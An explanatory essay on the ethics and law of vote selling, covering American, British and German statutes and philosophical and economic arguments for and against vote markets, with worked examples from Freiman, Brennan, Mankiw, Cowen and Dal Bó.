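# Should people be allowed to sell their votes? The arguments for and against vote markets

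## What selling a vote means and how the law treats it

Vote selling is the exchange of a vote in a public election for money or some other private benefit. Nearly every state makes it a crime, and until recently philosophers took the ban for granted. Since 2011 several have defended the practice, and some also propose a vote market, in which people could legally buy and sell votes. The dispute is about how a sale affects the buyer, the seller and everyone else who has to live with the result.

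Suppose two candidates are running for mayor. Nora hardly cares who wins and Tom cares a great deal, so Tom offers Nora $50 to vote for his candidate. She accepts, and on election day she votes as agreed.

The deal could take two forms. In paid performance, Nora keeps her ballot and casts it as Tom asks, so Tom buys a service from her. Freiman's *Vote Markets* (2014) draws here on the philosopher Jason Brennan, who compares this to a drug trial, in which the manufacturer pays a volunteer to take an experimental drug but does not come to own the volunteer's body. With a transferable ballot, the right to cast Nora's ballot passes to Tom, who then votes twice. Freiman compares this to a surrogacy contract, which transfers rights over a child whom nobody owns. On either account, Nora can sell her vote without owning it as she owns her bicycle, so the fact that votes are not property is not by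 itself an objection to vote markets.

Someone who pays a voter to vote a certain way has to trust the voter or find a way to see the marked ballot, and Freiman concedes that an enforceable market of this kind could not keep voting secret. Transferable ballots can stay secret because the buyer marks the paper in person, but the state has to recognise the transfer.

Both forms assume a real exchange. In *What Is Vote Buying?* (2005), the political scientists Schaffer and Schedler set two conditions for one. First, the buyer must get something that would not have come free. If Nora already meant to vote for Tom's candidate, Tom gets nothing for the $50 he pays her. Second, both sides must understand the payment as part of an exchange. When a party hands out rice a week before polling day, one family may see an offer with a condition attached and another may see a present. By this standard,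 much of what newspapers report as vote buying is not a purchase, because the buyer gained nothing or the payment was a gift.

### Practices that resemble a sale

Tom might have paid Nora merely to turn out, leaving the choice of candidate to her. Schaffer and Schedler distinguish payments aimed at how people vote from payments aimed at whether they vote. A party can pay its own lukewarm supporters to go to the polls, or pay its opponents' supporters to stay at home. Payment for turnout doesn't try to change the voter's judgement of the candidates, but it is still partisan if the buyer chooses carefully whom to pay. The two kinds of payment can also be hard to tell apart. Votebeat (2024) reported that during that year's US presidential campaign, a company offered to pay people who made a plan to vote if they also posted insults about Donald Trump. Experts disagreed about whether the offer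 was legal.

Citizens can also trade votes for votes. Joseph Bowen, writing on the University of Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, imagines Ann, who supports party A, and Ben, who supports party B. Both dislike party C most. Ann lives where the race is between B and C, and Ben lives where it is between A and C, so they agree to vote for each other's party. Labour and Green supporters in Britain organised a similar swap to keep Conservatives out of Parliament. Bowen finds this easier to defend than buying someone's vote for five pints of beer, because rich citizens have no advantage and both swappers still use their votes to shape how the country is governed. A reader replied that votes in closely fought districts are worth more than votes in safe ones, so people could trade them at two for one, which would favour those who happened to live in close districts. That is a fair point, but an advantage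 based on where people live is much less troubling than one based on money, because it does not add to the power that rich people already have.

Legislators also trade votes with each other, which political scientists call logrolling. For example, one supports a colleague's farm bill and the colleague supports a new bridge in return. Freiman regards logrolling as barter, the same in principle as a cash sale. According to Freiman, authorities have sometimes treated it as illegal and sometimes as legal, and they rarely prosecute even when the trade is public knowledge.

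Clientelism is politics in which parties give voters private benefits in return for support. It overlaps with vote selling, but it usually lasts longer and is vaguer about the price. Nora and Tom owe each other nothing after one election, while a client and a patron may never settle their obligations. A local patron finds someone a job, helps with a hospital bill and sends a wedding present, and the family feels that it owes the patron something at election time. Schaffer and Schedler call these moral debts. They quote an observer in the Philippines who says that voters hired by a candidate as paid poll watchers feel a debt of gratitude and repay it at the ballot box, although nobody asked for their votes.

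### The law in three countries

The United States has two federal bans. The broader one, section 10307(c) of title 52 of the U.S. Code, makes it a crime to pay, offer to pay or accept payment "either for registration to vote or for voting". If Tom gives Nora ten dollars to vote for whomever she likes, both have broken the law, and each could face a fine of up to $10,000, up to five years in prison, or both. The section applies only when a federal office is on the ballot, but this is a weak limit. The Department of Justice's manual for prosecutors of election offences lists cases in which courts applied the section to payments for votes in races for sheriff and school board, because a federal candidate appeared on the same ballot. The section applies even if that candidate is unopposed.

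Anything with a monetary value can count as a bribe, including liquor, lottery chances and food stamps. Free rides to the polls and paid time off are lawful because they help people who have already decided to vote. The Department justifies the ban on the grounds that people are entitled not to vote, that those who do vote are entitled not to have bribed ballots dilute their own, and that the choice of leaders should not become "a spending contest". The last reason is an early form of what philosophers now treat as the main objection to vote markets.

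The older and narrower law, section 597 of title 18, bans paying someone to vote, to withhold a vote, or to vote for or against a candidate. It also bans accepting the money. The maximum sentence is one year in prison, or two if the violation was wilful. Unlike section 10307(c), section 597 explicitly covers payment for not voting.

In Britain, a person commits bribery under section 113 of the *Representation of the People Act 1983* by giving money or procuring a job to induce a voter "to vote or refrain from voting". The voter also commits bribery by accepting such a benefit or agreeing to accept it. A neighbouring section covers treating, the old custom of plying voters with "meat, drink, entertainment or provision". Bribery carries up to a year in prison on conviction before a jury, according to the section on *Prosecutions for corrupt practices* (2020).

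Under section 108b of Germany's Criminal Code, anyone who offers, promises or grants a benefit in exchange for not voting, or for voting in a particular way, faces up to five years in prison or a fine, and so does anyone who demands or accepts such a benefit. International IDEA's *Is there a ban on vote buying?* gives the provision in German and English.

Tom and Nora would therefore be criminals in all three countries, though in the United States this depends on what else was on the ballot. The laws differ on payment for turning out. It is an offence under the American law, and the British wording is broad enough to cover it, but the German section names only abstention and voting "in a particular manner". All three laws are less strict than Schaffer and Schedler about what counts as a sale. A British voter who takes the money and then votes as they had already intended has still committed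 bribery, and in Germany the crime is complete once the buyer has made the offer.

### Outsiders, and two meanings of coercion

A sale that suits both Tom and Nora can leave somebody else worse off. Economists use the word externality for a harm or benefit that a deal brings to people who did not agree to it, such as smoke from a factory. Arthur Okun, an economist, gives another example in *Rights and Dollars*: nobody may give up the right to call the fire brigade in return for a lower tax bill, because the neighbours would be less safe. A vote sale affects everyone who will live under the mayor Nora helped to elect. One vote hardly ever changes a result, so her sale usually does them no harm. The harm may be large if her vote is decisive, and if thousands of people sell, at least one of the sales is likely to matter. Okun nevertheless doubted that externalities could explain the ban on trading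 votes. He put it down mainly to dignity, writing that whoever buys your vote "can buy power over you".

People outside the deal also cannot opt out of its effects. A town's taxes and by-laws bind even those who voted against the mayor, and courts and police enforce them. This enforcement of collective decisions by law, and ultimately by force, is called state coercion. It follows every election, whether or not votes were bought, and vote markets raise the question of whether money should decide who controls it.

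Writers on elections also use "coercion" to mean a threat against the voter. For example, an employer hints at dismissal, a party worker mentions the family's place on a welfare list, or a husband insists on seeing the ballot. This is better called pressure on sellers. It wrongs the seller, whereas the complaint about state coercion belongs to the seller's neighbours. A law that stopped every threat would not address the neighbours' complaint, and many sellers could still be frightened in a market where nobody outside the deal lost anything.

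The statutes treat threats and payments as separate offences. Section 10307(b) of the American law covers intimidation, and another subsection bans payment. Britain has an offence of undue influence, which Parliament rewrote with effect from November 2023. It covers violence, threats of financial loss and "undue spiritual pressure". The Bundeswahlleiterin, the official who runs Germany's federal elections, lists blackmailing voters and bribing voters as two offences. So a country could in principle legalise payment and still punish threats.

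If Nora sells her vote because the rent is due, nobody has threatened her. Okun still thought that trades people make as a last resort could not be fair, and that a ban protects the poor from having to make them. But the ban leaves Nora with the same rent to pay and $50 less to pay it with. Okun recognized this, and held that a society that closes off such a way out takes on a duty to provide a better one. He admitted that societies often fail in duties of this kind.

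### Three questions and a short history

Much of the argument about vote selling goes wrong because people confuse three questions. Did Nora do something morally wrong when she took the money? Should the state punish her? Would it be wise to set up a regulated market in which thousands of people sell their votes?

Showing that selling a vote is wrong does not show that it should be a crime. One of Freiman's examples is a vote for an openly racist candidate, which is a bad use of the vote, yet officials count it and nobody goes to prison for it. Someone could also think that Nora's sale was harmless but that a market would still be a mistake, for instance because the state could not enforce the contracts without giving up the secret ballot. Freiman accepts that this is possible. He defends vote markets in principle and leaves open whether any country should introduce one.

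Economists took up the subject before philosophers did. In 1970 James Tobin remarked, in a line that both Okun and Freiman quote, that a good second-year graduate student could prove in a short examination answer that voluntary trade in votes makes both sellers and buyers better off. Tobin opposed vote markets anyway, because he thought they would let the rich gain more control than the poor over what the state forces people to do. Others studied how such a market would behave, and some argued that it would reflect how strongly people care about an election, which a simple head count cannot do.

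Philosophers seemed to agree that votes should not be bought and sold. Michael Sandel, a critic of the spread of markets into civic life, wrote in lectures published in 2000 that "No one defends the outright purchase and sale of votes". Debra Satz, who wrote a book on which things should not be for sale, said nearly the same in 2010. Sandel used this agreement to argue against campaign promises aimed at narrow interests. If everybody already condemns cash for votes, he reasoned, then showing that a respectable practice is essentially the same is enough to condemn that practice too.

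The agreement did not last. In 2011 Brennan argued in *The Ethics of Voting* that buying and selling votes is morally permissible under certain conditions. That answers the moral question but not the legal one. In 2014 Freiman argued that, under suitable rules, the state should not prohibit sales. According to Freiman, no philosopher had made that case before. He found only two arguments for prohibition in the philosophical literature. The wealth objection is that a vote market would give the rich more political power than the poor. The civic argument, which Freiman calls the republican argument, is that a vote is a public responsibility, to be used for the common good, and so is not for sale. He thought neither was decisive. He said the same of his own case, because it depends partly on how a legal market would turn out, and nobody has the evidence to tell.

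## The case for letting people sell their votes

Freiman calls his case for vote markets prima facie, meaning that it holds unless there is a good enough reason against it. He compares vote sales with pork-barrel spending, and he also argues from what the buyer and seller gain, from the freedom that voters already have, and from how strongly people feel about an election. The last three arguments are short enough to write out in steps, which makes it easier to see where critics disagree.

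### Both sides expect to gain

The first argument works for apples as well as for votes.

1. People agree to a trade only if they value what they get more than what they give up.
2. So when someone sells a vote voluntarily, buyer and seller both expect to be better off.
3. If the people who take part in a practice expect to gain from it, that is a reason to permit it.
4. So there is a reason to permit vote sales.

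Tom would rather have Nora's vote than his $50, and Nora would rather have the $50. Either might regret the trade later, but the argument is only that both expect to be better off when they make it.

A formula in *The Institutions of Democracy* (Umbers 2017), a doctoral thesis that defends the ban on vote buying, shows why Nora's price makes sense, though it may seem low for a share in choosing the mayor. A vote's worth to its holder is the probability that it will be decisive multiplied by what she would gain from the result she prefers. Suppose the better mayor would be worth $5,000 to Nora, and her chance of casting the decisive vote is one in 100,000. Her vote is then worth five cents to her, leaving aside any satisfaction she takes in voting. Real buyers have paid far more than that. Freiman reports that when two candidates for county commissioner in Dodge County, Georgia, bid for votes,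 the price was between $20 and $40. The winner's margin was 31 votes out of about 11,000.

The same arithmetic also makes trouble for the argument. Umbers describes a case, from work by Michael and Levis Kochin, in which all the sellers gain from their own sales and all of them end up worse off. Suppose a proposal would cost every citizen $100, and its one rich backer offers $20 to anyone who will vote for it. (Umbers uses letters instead of dollars.) Nora knows that her own vote will almost certainly not decide the matter, so she faces these results:

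| | The others refuse and the proposal fails | The others sell and the proposal passes |
|---|---|---|
| Nora sells | She gains $20 | She loses $80 |
| Nora refuses | She gains nothing | She loses $100 |

Nora is $20 better off if she sells, whatever the others do. The same is true of everyone else, so they all sell without anyone lying to them or threatening them. The proposal passes, and each of them is $80 poorer.

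The example is consistent with the claim that each seller gains from her own sale, since Nora would have been worse off refusing. But it also shows that sales can each benefit the person who makes them and together leave the sellers worse off, since every seller in the example would have done better under a ban. The encyclopedia entry *The Ethics of Voting* (not Brennan's book of the same name) makes the general point that people who would trade votes if a market existed may not want the market to exist.

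A defender of vote markets could reply that a rival could have outbid the backer with money collected from the citizens, who each stood to lose $100. But each citizen would be tempted to leave the contributions to others, for the same reason that each was tempted to sell. Umbers allows that a carefully designed market might avoid some of these problems, for instance by letting only people below a certain level of wealth buy votes. The chance to gain more political power might even lead some citizens to learn more about politics. Umbers thinks an argument along these lines could succeed but is very unlikely to.

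Freiman answers the general worry about mass selling by comparing it to uninformed voting. A few ignorant votes do little damage and millions may do a great deal, yet hardly anyone wants to bar ignorant people from voting. He concedes that the two cases might differ morally. This is also a slightly different argument, because it relies on how much freedom voters already have to do harm rather than on anyone gaining from a sale.

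### "What makes you boss?"

That freedom is the basis of the second argument, which Freiman calls the presumption of voter liberty.

1. The state lets citizens use their votes selfishly, ignorantly and even unjustly.
2. So there is a presumption that citizens may use their votes as they see fit, and whoever wants to forbid a particular use must justify the ban.
3. Selling a vote is one way of using it.
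4. So whoever wants to forbid vote sales must justify the ban.

The conclusion is only that opponents of vote markets bear the burden of proof. They may still meet it, but it isn't enough to say that Nora's sale is distasteful or that it will help a bad candidate.

Freiman takes his best line from the philosopher David Estlund, who argued against giving more power to people who know more about politics. Estlund grants that some people know better than others what a government should do, but denies that their knowledge entitles them to rule: "You might be right, but what makes you boss?" He relies on the principle that nobody may rule over others without a justification acceptable to every "qualified" point of view, though he doesn't say in detail what makes a point of view qualified. Freiman puts the same question to people who would stop a vote sale. Suppose a neighbour tells Nora that selling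 her vote to Tom will give the town a worse mayor. The neighbour may be right, but he might also be right that her unpaid vote would give the town a worse mayor, and he plainly has no authority to stop her from casting that. Freiman asks what gives him the authority to stop her when she sells it.

One possible objection is that anyone willing to sell a vote has misunderstood what a vote is for, so her point of view does not qualify. Freiman anticipates this and points out that states presume adults to be qualified and do not test them before they vote. Anyone who presses the objection further is making the civic argument, and has taken on the burden that Freiman wanted to assign.

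I would put more weight on the third step. According to Brennan's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, *The Ethics and Rationality of Voting*, the right to vote requires the state to let a citizen cast a vote and then to count it. That does not settle whether she may also take money for it. A ban on sales also restricts Nora much less than a ban on bad votes would, since she can still vote for Tom's candidate, for an open racist, or for nobody. Freiman thinks the state could disallow votes for a candidate who favoured slavery or genocide and was about to win, and he finds no evidence that vote markets would bring about anything so terrible. Preventing a catastrophe is the right standard for taking a candidate away from voters, but a ban on sales leaves them every candidate, so it should need less justification.

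The philosopher James Stacey Taylor objects to the presumption that whoever wants to ban vote selling must justify the ban. That presumption makes sense for most goods, because people will trade them unless somebody stops them. In Taylor's view, though, legalising vote sales would not be enough to create a market, because buyers would also need help from public institutions to check that sellers had voted as agreed. In *Impartiality and democracy*, Jeffers (2022) sums up the objection by saying that those who favour a vote market also bear a burden of proof, since they are asking the state to help create it.

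Freiman could reply that ordinary markets also depend on the state, since courts enforce contracts for apples and cars. But a court can deal with a broken apple contract without changing how apples are grown. To enforce Nora's promise, the state would have to let someone see her ballot or run a system for transferring ballots. Either would change how the state conducts elections for everyone.

Still, Taylor's point doesn't cover every sale. Tom can trust Nora, and the Dodge County candidates bought votes without official help. The presumption of voter liberty may therefore be a reason not to prosecute Tom and Nora, but it doesn't show that the state should set up an exchange where strangers buy votes by the thousand.

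Taylor's other objection concerns autonomy, a person's ability to run her own life. Defenders of disputed markets often reason that autonomy is valuable and that taking away an option reduces it, so people should be free to sell unless there is a strong case against it. Taylor replies that more options do not always make a person more autonomous. If a person takes what he calls a constraining option, she will probably be less able to exercise her autonomy later. He thinks the option to sell one's vote in a legal market would be constraining.

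Suppose the tenants of a town sell their votes to a group of landlords, who use them to abolish the rules against sudden eviction. Each tenant gains $50 but has much less control over where they live. The tenants have lost real autonomy by using a freedom that the market gave them. But this happens only if many people sell. If Nora alone sells, she is about as free as before. The tenants could also lose this protection by voting carelessly without being paid, and no one proposes to ban that.

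So Taylor has a good answer to people who defend vote markets on the ground that options make us free. It is a weaker answer to Estlund's question, which is about who may decide, not whether the decision is good for the person who makes it. The entry on *The Ethics of Voting* answers Estlund more directly, suggesting that if some people would prefer to have no market, that could be reason enough to restrict the liberty to sell. As stated, this principle is too broad, since it could also justify stopping people from voting for socialists because their neighbours would prefer that they didn't. The argument is much more convincing when the sellers themselves want the ban, as they might well under the $100 proposal.

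### Counting how much people care

An ordinary election records which candidate each voter prefers but not how strongly. Freiman gives an extreme example in which 50.01% of voters slightly prefer candidate A and would switch if they thought A even marginally worse. The other 49.99% support candidate B so strongly that they will all emigrate if A wins. A wins under majority rule, but Freiman thinks it plausible that B's victory would be better, and a vote market would make that victory possible.

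In an electorate of a million, A would have 500,100 supporters and B would have 499,900. B's side would need to buy only 101 votes from A's side to win. The sellers hardly care who wins and should accept a small payment, while the buyers are ready to leave the country and should offer a large one. The argument, then, is this:

1. Other things being equal, an election is better if its result reflects how much people care as well as how many are on each side.
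2. In a vote market, people who care a great deal would buy votes from people who care little.
3. So, other things being equal, a vote market would improve elections.

Jeffers reports that public choice theorists, who use economics to study politics, claim that voters with stronger preferences tend to know more about the question. If so, a market would also move votes towards better-informed people.

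The example makes the first premise look more secure than it is. Emigration suggests that B's supporters have a lot at stake, perhaps their homes or their safety. But people can also care intensely about things that are none of their business. If 49.99% of voters passionately wanted to close the mosques and the rest were mildly opposed, few of us would think that passion was a reason to close them.

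The second premise also has problems. What people will pay depends on how much money they have as well as how much they care, so a price can be a poor measure of how strongly they feel. Sellers may also lie about their political preferences, and the entry on *The Ethics of Voting* calls it implausible to assume that they would not. A voter who already supports B has an incentive to pose as a wavering supporter of A and collect the payment. By Schaffer and Schedler's standard this would not be a real purchase, and B's side would have to pay for many such votes before it reached the 101 it needed.

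*Democracy Undone* (Casella and Turban, 2012), a theoretical analysis of competitive vote markets, finds that the minority has a systematic advantage. Freiman's argument requires the minority to win when it cares much more than the majority, but this advantage extends beyond such cases.

The argument looks better for sellers who have no preference. Freiman says that if Nora would be equally content with either mayor, her preferences are satisfied however Tom uses her vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument by Sheehy that indifferent people act unfairly when they vote, because their votes might defeat a majority who do care. A sale would partly meet that complaint, since Nora's vote would reflect what Tom wants, but voters on the other side could fairly answer that Tom had already voted once.

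Money is also not the only way for voters to show how strongly they feel. Freiman mentions the Borda count, in which voters rank the candidates and each place in the ranking earns points, and approval voting, in which they may support as many candidates as they like. He prefers prices because buyers and sellers can negotiate them finely. Some economists would instead give each voter a fixed budget of vote credits to spread over several questions. A voter could then gain more say on one question only by giving up some say on another. If credits work, the goal of making elections reflect strength of feeling doesn't justify letting people sell their votes for cash.

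### Brennan's condition

Brennan makes a moral argument, and he defends far fewer sales. He thinks voters, paid or unpaid, must choose candidates or policies that they justifiably expect to promote the common good, or else abstain. He wrote in the magazine Berfrois that there is no duty to vote, but that citizens who won't do the work of becoming good voters should stay at home rather than "pollute the polls".

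Brennan thinks careless or malicious voting is wrong even though one vote almost never changes the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his example, in which a hundred soldiers are about to shoot an innocent child. Each bullet would kill her, and you cannot stop them. They invite you to fire the hundred-and-first shot. The child will die whatever you do, but most people are sure that you should not join in. Brennan thinks people have a duty to stay out of harmful group activities when this requires little sacrifice, and he counts careless or malicious voting among them. The comparison is imperfect because the soldiers know they are killing someone, while bad voters usually mean well.

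If Brennan is right, a paid vote is wrong only if the same vote would be wrong unpaid. Suppose Nora has studied the candidates and has good reason to think that Tom's candidate would be better for the town. She may vote for that candidate for nothing, so she may also do it for $50 from Tom. If she has no idea which candidate is better, she shouldn't vote, paid or not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two cases in which payment looks harmless or better, and in which it is hard to say what the buyer has done wrong. In one, someone pays indifferent people to vote for women's rights. In the other, someone pays a well-informed citizen to vote as her conscience tells her, because turnout is low.

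Few actual sales would pass this test. According to *Civic Conscience*, a review of *The Ethics of Voting* in the Catholic magazine *America*, Brennan believes that many voters, perhaps most, fall short of his standard even without payment. Jeffers calls Brennan's defence of vote selling "rather modest" and compares it to allowing blackjack dealers and bartenders to work only when they will clearly benefit their customers. The comparison is fair, and it shows how little Brennan's view supports a market in which votes go to the highest bidder. Brennan's view is still consistent with Freiman's, since a wrongful sale need not be a crime.

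### If you may do it for free

Brennan later made his claim about votes part of a much wider one, which he defends with Peter Jaworski. Brennan and Jaworski (2015), *If You May Do It for Free, You May Do It for Money*, argues that if people may permissibly have something and give it away, they may also sell it in at least some circumstances. Some sales are still wrong for other reasons. It is wrong to buy a stolen iPad, but it would also be wrong to accept it as a gift. If Kevin has promised Jane that he won't sell his vintage camera, selling it is wrong because it breaks his promise, even though people may generally sell cameras.

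In one of Brennan and Jaworski's test cases, Mary does not plan to vote on election day in 2016. Her friend Natalie, an activist, offers her $100 to vote for every Democrat on the ballot, and Mary does so. Brennan and Jaworski argue that if Mary may vote that way for free, she may also do it for money, and Natalie may pay her. They admit that most people would say votes are not the kind of thing that should be for sale.

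Under Brennan's condition, Mary may vote a straight ticket only if she has good grounds for thinking it serves the common good. A person who wasn't going to vote until someone offered her $100 may have no such grounds, so the condition doesn't show that Mary did nothing wrong. It does imply that any fault lies in how she voted and not in the payment.

In Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, a debate about their book, Brennan and Jaworski explain how a critic could disprove their rule that people may do for money whatever they may do for free. The critic has to find an exception and show that the objection to it would survive every possible market design. If the critic objects that the rich would buy every election, Brennan and Jaworski can propose a spending limit, and if the objection is that buyers would inspect ballots, they can propose transferable ones. But a rule this easy to defend is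 of little use to a legislator. It could be true because one carefully regulated vote market would be acceptable, even if every market a real government was likely to create would be a disaster. Brennan accepts something close to this when he tells one critic that the rule is compatible with heavy regulation of everything.

The law professor Ilya Somin, writing in the same debate, accepts the rule but wants to keep the ban. In Cato Unbound's *Markets with Just a Few Limits* (2015), he grants that paying people to vote thoughtfully might do some good, but observes that the overwhelming majority of vote buyers in history have paid for votes that served their own narrow interests or followed a party line. A law that permitted only the good purchases would need an official definition of a good reason to vote, and Somin does not trust any government to write one. He is arguing about what the law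 should be and does not dispute Brennan's moral claim.

He also raises the case of juries. If people may take money to vote as they should, then presumably a juror may take money to reach the right verdict, or to think harder about the evidence. Brennan and Jaworski could say that jurors have sworn to be impartial, so a bribed juror is like Kevin with his camera. That would explain why the bribe is wrong without giving up the rule, but a critic could reply that voters have a public duty too, even though they don't swear to it. Somin thinks jurors and voters both differ from most sellers in two ways. They decide on behalf of strangers whose interests they have a duty to promote, and those strangers usually cannot protect themselves by refusing to deal with them.

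## The cost of a vote sale to people outside the deal

Somin's concern about people affected by a vote sale they never agreed to had come up eight years earlier in Michael Sandel's course on justice at Harvard. Sandel asked two visiting economists whether their support for voluntary exchange extended to selling votes. One of them, Greg Mankiw, said no and explained why on his blog the same day.

In *On Selling Votes*, Mankiw (2007) imagines three voters, Andy, Ben and Carl, deciding whether to pay for a public good, meaning something that everyone gets if anyone does. It would cost $9, paid for by a $3 tax on each of them. The good is worth $8 to Andy and nothing to Ben or Carl. In an ordinary vote, Ben and Carl reject it, which is the better result because the good costs $9 and is worth only $8 to the three of them combined.

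Now Andy buys Ben's vote for $4, and the project passes. Andy gets $8 of benefit, pays $3 in tax and $4 to Ben, and ends up $1 ahead. Ben collects $4, pays $3 in tax and is also $1 ahead. Carl pays $3 in tax and gets nothing. Andy and Ben gain $2 between them, but Carl loses $3, so the group is $1 poorer.

This answers the argument that a vote sale is good because the buyer and seller both expect to gain. They do gain here, but some of their gain is Carl's money. Mankiw doesn't claim that sales always do harm. If Andy valued the project at $10, the sale would leave the group $1 richer, though Carl would still lose his $3.

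### Persuasion and honest majorities

Sandel also opposes vote markets, but in a reply that Mankiw posted he denied that externalities could be the reason. Suppose the project is a tax to improve the schools, and Andy persuades Ben that good schools will raise the value of his house. Ben now values the project at $4 and votes for it. Carl loses $3, just as he did when Ben sold his vote, but nobody would ban persuasion to protect him.

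In a 2007 Econlib post, the economist Bryan Caplan went further and argued that the harm comes from voting itself, which always allows some people to impose costs on others: "If you're afraid of vote-selling, you should be afraid of voting as well." A simple example supports him. Suppose Andy and Ben each value the project at $4 from the start. They vote for it without any payment, and everyone ends up exactly as well off as they were after the sale.

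| | Andy buys Ben's vote for $4 | Andy persuades Ben, who now values the project at $4 | Andy and Ben each value it at $4 and nobody pays anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andy | +$1 | +$5 | +$1 |
| Ben | +$1 | +$1 | +$1 |
| Carl | −$3 | −$3 | −$3 |
| All three | −$1 | +$3 | −$1 |

Sandel is right that Carl's loss does not distinguish a sale from persuasion, but the project's total value does. When Ben changes his mind, and is right about his house, the project is worth $4 more than before. When Ben takes $4 from Andy, the project's value does not change. So a payment can pass a wasteful project without convincing anybody that it is worth having. Persuasion can also pass a wasteful project if Andy lies about the schools, but Ben has to believe the lie.

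Caplan is right that honest majorities also waste money at the expense of minorities. But one of his readers sensibly replied that a person can fear voting and fear it even more when votes are for sale. Mankiw's argument therefore depends on a comparison. Every election has externalities, so they can't justify a ban by themselves, but they could if vote sales made wasteful results more common than ordinary voting does.

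Mankiw's example also leaves out the possibility that Carl makes Ben a counteroffer. Andy can pay at most $5 for Ben's vote, which would leave Ben $2 ahead after tax. Carl stands to lose $3 if the project passes, so he could offer Ben $2.50 to vote no, and the project would fail. Carl would then have paid $2.50 to block a project that would have failed anyway under a ban on vote sales, and Andy might still offer to buy Carl's vote.

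### Why a vote sells for so little

The economist Tyler Cowen argued in *Should we let people sell votes?* (Marginal Revolution, 2007) that vote sales are dangerous because individual votes would sell for too little. In a society of 9,999 people, one vote is worth almost nothing to the person who holds it, but a block of 5,000 is worth as much as the largest sum the winner could extract from everyone else. A buyer can therefore acquire a majority for little money and use it to extract far more from the rest of society.

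Suppose Nora's town has 100,000 other voters. A buyer wants a measure passed that would cost every voter $1,000, and he offers $5 a vote. Nora has no idea what the others will do, so she treats each of them as a coin toss, equally likely to sell or refuse. Her own vote is decisive only if exactly 50,000 of them sell. The number of sellers will usually fall within about 300 of 50,000, so an exact tie is one of several hundred fairly likely results. With N other voters, its probability is close to

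√(2 / (πN)).

For N = 100,000, this is 0.25%. By selling, Nora takes a 0.25% risk of losing $1,000, an expected loss of about $2.50. The offer is twice that, so she accepts.

Every other voter can make the same calculation, so the buyer gets the 50,001 votes needed for about $250,000, or $5 each. The measure then costs the voters about $100 million, or $1,000 each, which leaves each person who sold a vote $995 worse off.

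Nora's arithmetic was right, but she counted only her own loss. By selling her vote for $5, she created a 0.25% chance that the town would lose $100 million. That is an expected loss of about $250,000, of which Nora bears $2.50 and other residents bear the rest.

The coin tosses in this calculation make Nora's vote look more valuable than it would usually be. If she thought the share of sellers was equally likely to be anything from 45% to 55%, the chance of a tie would be about one in 10,000 and her vote would be worth ten cents. The calculation also favours the buyer by assuming that he has no rivals, that he can be sure sellers will deliver, and that sellers act separately and care only about money. Cowen accepts that voters might refuse to sell as a matter of conscience. In that case, he says, legal vote-selling would do little harm but could not do any good either.

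People might also refuse to sell because they foresee that the measure will pass if everyone sells. Neeman (1999), in *The Freedom to Contract and the Free-Rider Problem*, explains why a town can't rely on this. Refusing to sell is like contributing to a public good, because the refuser gives up $5 and everybody shares the protection. There are only two situations in which nobody would want to change their own decision: everyone sells, since one refusal would achieve nothing, or exactly 50,001 people refuse, which is just enough to defeat the measure.

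If exactly 50,001 people refuse, each holds out because the measure would pass if she gave in. But if a refuser suspects that one person too few or too many has refused, she should take the money, because her refusal would not change the result. Neeman proves that in a large group, even slight uncertainty about what others will do is enough to make people stop refusing. A single buyer could then get everybody's vote for an arbitrarily low price and carry out a policy that leaves society worse off. The rich backer in Umbers's example, who offered citizens $20 each to accept a $100 loss, could have offered much less.

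Neeman applies the same reasoning to an employer who offers each worker a tiny bonus for promising never to join a union. Every worker is better off accepting, and once most have accepted, the employer can cut everybody's pay to the least they will work for. Neeman calls the harm each signature does to others negligible, and suggests this is why prominent economists had defended such contracts. The harm from selling a single vote is negligible only when the result is already close to certain. When Nora sells hers in the coin-toss example, the expected harm to her neighbours is very large.

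### Paying extra for the decisive vote

Nora might still hesitate over that 0.25%. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007) shows how a buyer could remove even this worry and control a committee at no cost, provided he can reward decisive votes differently from other votes. The 2004 working paper of the same title gives an example. Three neighbours own a green together, and a developer wants to buy it cheaply and cover it with houses. The sale needs two votes out of three, and each neighbour would lose enjoyment worth $1,000 if it went through. The developer promises each of them a penny for voting yes, plus $1,000 if that vote is decisive.

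| | The other two both vote no | The other two split | The other two both vote yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| She votes no | $0 | $0 | Loses $1,000 |
| She votes yes | Gains 1 cent | Gains 1 cent | Loses $999.99 |

Voting yes leaves each neighbour a penny better off whatever the others do, so all three vote yes. With three yes votes, nobody's vote was decisive, so the developer keeps his promises by paying three cents in total. A single owner would have demanded at least $1,000. Talking it over beforehand doesn't help, because each neighbour would still gain a penny by breaking an informal agreement to vote no.

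The trick works for committees of any size and for any voting rule except unanimity. Under unanimity, every yes vote is decisive, so the developer would owe each of the three members the full $1,000.

It also requires a buyer who can see how everybody voted and whose promises the voters believe. Dal Bó works out what happens if the buyer can offer only a flat price per vote, or a payment that depends only on the result. The buyer must then spend close to $2,000, enough to fully compensate two of the three neighbours. The equivalent in Nora's town would be about $50 million, 200 times what the buyer paid in the earlier calculation.

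The two figures differ because Dal Bó counts a bribe as successful only if accepting it is best for the seller whatever the others do, including when her vote decides the outcome. Nora weighs that case by its tiny probability. Dal Bó's higher price is more realistic in a committee of three, where any member may well be decisive, but a buyer in an election with 100,000 voters can safely count on the lower one.

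### Rival buyers and organised sellers

Dekel, Jackson and Wolinsky (2008), in *Vote Buying*, found that a second buyer might do very little for people selling votes, although competition between buyers normally helps a seller. In their model, two parties take turns naming a price per vote. Neither may lower an offer, and when the bidding stops, voters sell to whichever party offers more. The party that gains more from winning gets its majority and pays almost nothing.

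In one example there are three voters, winning is worth 4.2 to the first party and 2.2 to the second, and bids must be whole numbers. The first party bids 1 per vote, buys two votes for a total of 2, and wins. The second party never bids because it knows the first would outbid it, and a losing party must still pay for the votes it has collected. Two of the three voters prefer the second party, but this doesn't change the result.

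Dekel and colleagues justify leaving decisive votes out of their calculation with the same coin tosses that Nora used. If even a small fraction of a large electorate votes at random, the chance that any one vote decides the result is close to zero. The low prices depend more on another assumption, that each party knows roughly what winning is worth to the other. In a related auction where the parties were less sure of this, the economists found that a seller could receive a substantial payment, and they expect the same could happen with votes. Prices are also much higher when parties can only promise to pay if they win, as with most campaign pledges.

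A rival would have saved Nora's town only if it stood to lose something like what the voters stood to lose. Dekel and colleagues note that the results would be efficient if each party valued winning in proportion to what its supporters would gain. A party that valued office for the sake of a small group of insiders would buy votes for their benefit, and vote-buying would make such groups more powerful.

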